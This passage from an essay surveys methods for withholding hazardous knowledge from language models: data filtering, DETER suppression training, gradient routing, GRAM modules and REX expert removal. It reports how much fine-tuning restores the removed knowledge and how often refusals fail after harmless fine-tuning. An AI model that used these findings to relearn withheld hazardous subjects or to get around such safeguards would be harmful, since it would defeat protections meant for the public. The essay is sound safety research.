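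The argument that text can't supply the jump is less convincing. It relies on one historical case, and the most important clue in that case was in print. Physicists had known for centuries that all bodies fall at the same rate, and by Einstein's time they had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity. In Newton's theory, this match is a coincidence. A model that searched the literature for unexplained coincidences could notice this one without any experience of falling. Zahavy accepts that a model might spot a contradiction between two published theories, which is a similar task.

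Even if Zahavy is right, a developer who wants to withhold a hazardous subject has little reason to be reassured. Misuse usually requires applying textbook laws of nature rather than discovering new ones, and Zahavy thinks models can apply known laws.

### Results that were in no training text

By the autumn of 2026, models far stronger than GPT-1900 were regularly finding things that nobody had written down. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, which OpenAI released on 6 October. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz,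 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several more results from ten days in November, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to the article, people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

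Mossel's objection is weak here. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training text, but people trying to prove a famous conjecture would be very unlikely to miss a published proof of it. In June, *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on the research problems behind 30 papers, found that they did poorly on work published after their training data ended, and concluded that they could not yet lead scientific discovery on their own. About four months later, these results contradicted that conclusion for mathematics.

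The proofs refute the view that a model can only repeat or rearrange what it has read. A theorem that follows from retained mathematics is in the inference closure of a strong enough model, even if its proof needs an idea that experts failed to find for decades. The proofs do not refute Zahavy, who expected models to become good at deduction and limited the proposal to the physical sciences. In mathematics the axioms are given, and somebody had already stated the conjecture.

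A model can also recover a fact about the past that nobody has published. Widely used American standards for digital signatures rely on particular elliptic curves generated from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain where they came from, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. An agency employee recalled that they came from a joke phrase, and people spent years looking for the phrase. Anthropic reports in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model found in under half an hour that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

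The agency's seeds are public and preserve a trace of how someone there produced them, so the method was recoverable. Anyone who suspects a particular generator can start it from different clock readings and check whether it produces the same seeds. If the clock counts whole seconds, ten years contain only about 315 million readings, which a computer can try quickly. The seeds reveal their origin much as the map in the lighthouse example reveals the length of the shadow. This still looks like the kind of fact a filter should be able to withhold, since no general principle implies it, but no document stated the answer, so a developer could not have removed one.

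### What a model can check for itself

Models could find a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and the origin of the seeds because a computer can check the answer in both cases. Lean rejects a faulty proof, and a wrong guess about the generator yields the wrong numbers. A model that can check its own work can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works, as talkie's testers did on a small scale with their 100 attempts.

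Many scientific questions have no such check. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) describes a harmless example in which OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins intended to attach to chosen targets. A laboratory made 322 of them, and 35 attached, about 11 percent. The model produced the designs by computation, but somebody had to make and test the proteins to find out which worked. VentureBeat's list contains a similar case, a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. A computer can check whether the framework's mathematics is consistent, but not whether nature behaves that way.

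Reasoning helps even less with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that the physicists at Livermore never needed for their paper design.

| Missing knowledge | What shows that an answer is right | Harmless example | What filtering can achieve against a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, algorithms and calculations | A proof checker or a running program | The time between high tides | Little, beyond delay |
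| Facts that left a trace in public records | Comparison with the record | The origin of the seeds | Little, unless the developer also removes the record |
| Results of experiments | A measurement | Which of the 322 proteins attach | Quite a lot, if no copy remains |
| Practical skill | Practice with real materials | Baking bread that rises | Little, because text teaches little of it anyway |

Computer attacks fall mostly in the first row. An attacker can often get a copy of the software and test an idea on it, so a strong model with ordinary programming knowledge and somewhere to run code can rediscover much of what a filter removes. Codebreaking is similar, because an attacker can usually tell when a message has become readable.

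Hazardous biology and chemistry depend more on experimental results and hands-on lab work, so filtering is more promising there. It is also more promising for test results from nuclear weapons research, but not for the theory, much of which follows from published physics.

This protection weakens when the user has a laboratory. The user can test the model's suggestions and report what happened, and the model can then improve them. Better models also reduce the number of tests. At the 11 percent success rate of OpenAI's proteins, and assuming that every design has the same independent chance of working, 20 designs would include at least one success about 90 percent of the time:

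1 − (1 − 0.11)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

At a 1 percent success rate, reaching the same probability would take about 230 designs. If a filter withholds the experimental results, the user has to run these tests, but needs fewer of them as models get better at predicting which designs will work.

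## Choosing what to add when exclusion is not enough

If a filtered model still answers questions about ocean tides, its developer needs to find out which of the five routes is responsible before choosing a remedy.

| How tides reach the model | How to test for it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Search the kept text for tide terms that the filter didn't use. Tighten the filter, retrain a small model and see whether its score drops | A better filter, or a training method that tolerates missed pages |
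| Transfer from related subjects | Compare filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes | A wider exclusion that includes the closest subjects |
| Inference from scattered hints | Plant invented facts with different numbers of hints, then ask about them | A wider exclusion that breaks every sufficient set of hints |
| Reasoning at the time of use | Ask open questions, with room for written steps and many attempts | Removal of premises that few people need, and otherwise monitoring and limits on who may ask |
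| Later supply | Add documents, a search tool and fine-tuning, and measure what each contributes | Limits on tools, documents and access, or training that makes the subject harder to relearn |

A wider exclusion also removes useful knowledge, and the gain can be small. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia. A narrow filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. A wide filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The model trained with the wide filter was worse at biology than the one trained with the narrow filter, but it was also worse at the three related subjects. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning after the wide filter and 85 million after the narrow one.

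A company that publishes a model's parameters can no longer enforce limits on tools, documents or access, so it can only try to make the hazardous subject harder for the model to relearn.

### Training against the removed text

DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, is an attempt to do that. A filter normally discards the documents it removes, but DETER uses some of them as negative examples. As in earlier work on token filtering, medicine is a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

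A classifier ranks the documents by medical content, and the filter removes the highest-ranked ones until 20 percent of the tokens are gone. The model trains on the rest in the usual way. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents, which contain 5 percent of all tokens. This step raises the prediction penalty instead of lowering it. In simplified form:

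- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × g(retained text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × g(removed text)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the step size, and g for the direction in which the penalty on that text rises fastest. The number c, which sets the strength of the suppression, was 5 in the main runs and 3 for the largest model.

To measure how much training recovery takes, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. The researchers applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the filtered model.

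| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's side effects were fairly small. In the largest model, it raised the penalty on general web text by 0.01 compared with no filtering. The effect was larger on biology, the closest retained subject. DETER raised the penalty on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59, but document filtering alone raised it by 0.44. Token filtering raised it by 1.01 and RMU by 1.13. DETER raised the penalty on correct medical answers by 4.09, so it mostly affected the intended subject. In the smallest model, DETER raised the biology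 penalty by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering alone. Larger models may separate the two subjects better, though the weaker suppression at the largest size probably also reduced the effect on biology.

Training procedures keep running averages of recent adjustments, which they use to choose the next one. Glarou and Jaggi kept one set of averages for ordinary training and another for suppression. When they used a single set for both in the smallest model, medicine looked far more thoroughly suppressed, but fine-tuning removed nearly all of the extra effect within the first few steps. The penalty on biology text also rose by 25.6, compared with 0.57 for separate averages. A developer who tested only the finished model's medical knowledge would therefore have chosen the worse version.

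They also tried starting suppression later. At 521 million parameters, starting after 60 percent of training made medical knowledge harder to recover, requiring 16 times as much effort as after filtering, but did more damage to biology. They tentatively suggest that a model at first uses much of the same machinery for medicine and other subjects, so early suppression is less selective. Larger models seem to separate the subjects sooner. Six more elaborate ways of suppressing medicine, such as training the model to imitate a weaker one, gave worse results than raising the penalty.

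The protection is still slight in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about twenty books, or 0.01 percent of the largest model's training data, and medical papers are easy to find. The count also depends heavily on the experiment. Shilov and colleagues' narrowly filtered model needed 85 million tokens to recover, 850 times as many as the largest filtered model here needed. These figures are therefore useful only for comparing methods within one study.

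The twentyfold advantage also depends on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi based it on how well the models predicted medical papers, the same kind of text used for fine-tuning. They also continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point of recovery and tested them on medical questions. DETER was still ahead of document filtering at the end, but token filtering had caught up with it. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering but haven't tested this.

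The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from one subject and four small models, each pretrained only once. Classifier errors could also do more harm with DETER than with ordinary filtering, because DETER may train the model against a biology paper misclassified as medicine, whereas a filter would only withhold it.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part

DETER makes medicine harder to relearn for everyone, including a clinic that downloads the model. A company could serve both the clinic and the public by training one model on filtered text and another on all the text, but with several sensitive subjects it would need many models. Some researchers have therefore tried to make a single model store each subject in its own part, so that the company can delete a sensitive part for most users and keep it for a few.

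*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for doing this. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout the model after each batch of text. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on what the text is about. In the tides example, the developer would add spare neurons to the model and label the pages about tides. The whole model would predict the text on those pages, but the learning would happen mainly in the spare neurons. After training, the developer would delete the spare neurons and briefly train the rest of the model on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion.

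Gradient routing can work even when many pages have no label. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one place in a model, and found that related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had become associated with that place too. They call this absorption. Once the spare neurons help to predict text about a subject, they also do so on unlabelled pages, which leaves the rest of the model less to learn from those pages. In an experiment with children's stories, the excluded subject was forests and trees. Gradient routing removed more of that subject than filtering did whenever some of the forest stories lacked a label. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

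Shilov and colleagues developed a version that does less damage, and measured absorption in small models trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish was the excluded domain, and they left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

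If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues' method removed more biology knowledge than either filter at any level of general ability. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, the same as after the wide filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 percent. If a user puts the missing information in the prompt, Shilov and colleagues expect the method to work no better than filtering.

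Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects with a method they call GRAM, which trains a model with a separate module for each excluded subject. Deleting different combinations of modules gives 16 versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. At every size they tested, GRAM models performed much like filtered ones on both the removed and the retained subjects. When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so it removed more of the knowledge.

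The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that gradient routing is more promising than filtering because it tolerates wrong labels and allows flexible access. This seems right for a company that wants several versions of a model and has a poor classifier. When the labels are complete, though, filtering removes a subject about as well and is much simpler.

The experiment with hidden labels is also easier than real conditions, because a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as overlooking every sailor's memoir. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, along with how to turn a GRAM model into a chat assistant. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied it to its production models.

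Other experiments show how the separation can fail. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to separate memorised passages from general ability. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers deleted anything, and it depended more and more on the neurons they meant to delete as training went on. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each source its own pattern of extra neurons, which a developer can switch off without changing any parameters. Switching off an article's neurons mostly removed the facts that appeared only in that article. To remove a fact that appears in many articles, a developer would presumably have to find every one of those articles and switch off its neurons.

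Removable parts could also preserve useful knowledge that a filter throws away. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on handwritten digits and treated 5 to 9 as unsafe. Only the unsafe digits had thick strokes. The researchers split each caption into the digit's identity and its thickness, and used separate parts of the model to learn them. After they removed the unsafe part, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4, which it had never seen, but not the digits 5 to 9. A model trained only on safe digits would have had no examples of thick strokes. Pages about tides also teach some general physics and geography, but a page of prose is much harder to split this way than a caption.

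### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and gradient routing require a new pretraining run. REX, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced in October, works on finished models of a common type called mixture-of-experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX has three main steps:

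1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most often compared with ordinary text. Add copies of these experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and ordinary text changes only the original experts. Additional penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text elsewhere.
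3. Delete the copies, and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

The company can put the copies back for authorised users. Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, answered 80.8 percent of WMDP-Bio questions correctly with the copies and 32.4 percent without them. Removing the copies also lowered its score on MMLU, the general exam, from 80.1 to 77.2 percent.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the removal would survive further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores.

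| Model | Original | REX, copies removed | REX, fine-tuned with the copies attached, then removed | REX, fine-tuned after removal | RMU alone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

The paper emphasises the contrast between 42.8 and 78.3 percent on Qwen3.5. The 42.8 percent is the score after the company fine-tunes the model with the hazardous experts attached and then deletes them. A person who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so they would get a score closer to 63.0 percent. That score came from instructions that left out the life sciences, so fine-tuning on hazardous text would probably restore more.

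REX is therefore more useful for protecting a model during the company's own later training than for protecting it from the public. Deleting the experts is also not enough on its own, since the three models still scored between 63 and 70 percent before the RMU cleanup. REX also reduces accuracy in related subjects. On Intern-S2, accuracy in ten biology and health subjects was 68.2 percent after REX, compared with 85.8 percent after the cleanup alone.

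### What ignorance costs

Even removing all hazardous knowledge from the training data could make a model less safe if the model then failed to recognise dangerous requests. The evidence for this comes mainly from offensive text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on clean web pages mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the raw models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none, as long as the share of 4chan text was not too high. It is probably easier to steer a model away from something it can clearly tell apart from everything else.

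In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect and used it to argue for rewriting harmful text rather than deleting it. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then gave all the models the usual training in refusing harmful requests and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

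| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, with conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

A language model did the rewriting. One original web page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they happened. The conversations and moral lessons came from the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5. Finally, the researchers put a warning tag into harmful passages during training and had the finished model avoid continuations that made the tag likely. This reduced the success rate to 8.4 percent.

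The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about the effect of filtering out one hazardous subject. Keeping only pages with a score of 0 removes everything even mildly sensitive, including many ordinary examples of people discussing harm. Maini and colleagues also measured whether a model goes along with a request, not whether its answer would work. A model that agrees to explain something it knows nothing about may mislead people, but it gives little help to someone planning harm.

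There is also evidence that a model can refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford's chat model refused health questions more reliably after they removed medical tokens from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works on precise facts but not on general habits, which could reconcile these results.

The same distinction limits where rewriting is useful. Maini and colleagues want their rewritten pages to preserve the facts, which makes sense for the history of lynching. If the facts are dangerous, a rewritten page with a warning would still teach them. A developer could instead delete the technical details and keep or write text that explains why the subject is dangerous and how to decline questions about it.

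A classifier can help to make that division. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes one that separates pages that discuss a harm from pages that are harmful themselves. A similar classifier for tides could keep a newspaper's warning to walkers about being cut off by the sea, and remove the tide tables. The published classifier misses 19 percent of the harmful pages in its test set. A page that only discusses a hazard may also contain a hint that helps a model infer what was removed.

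A model's ignorance also hinders defenders. Vaccine researchers need some of the same biology as someone trying to make a weapon, and people who repair software need to understand attacks. Removable parts would let a company give these users a more knowledgeable model. The company could also teach a filtered model the missing subject later, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Shilov and colleagues cite studies which suggest that later training may be less effective than including the material in pretraining. Roland and colleagues, however, added subjects to a filtered model with LoRA adapters (small attachable sets of parameters) and got results close to those of a model that had learned the subject from the start. The small amount of text on each subject may have made this easier. Performance generally fell when they attached several adapters at once, while GRAM's modules worked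 well together, so GRAM may suit a laboratory that needs more than one restricted subject.

All of these arrangements depend on the company correctly deciding whom to trust. A large laboratory can probably prove that it needs knowledge of virology. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have just as good a reason to ask about attacks on it, but may have no institution to vouch for them.
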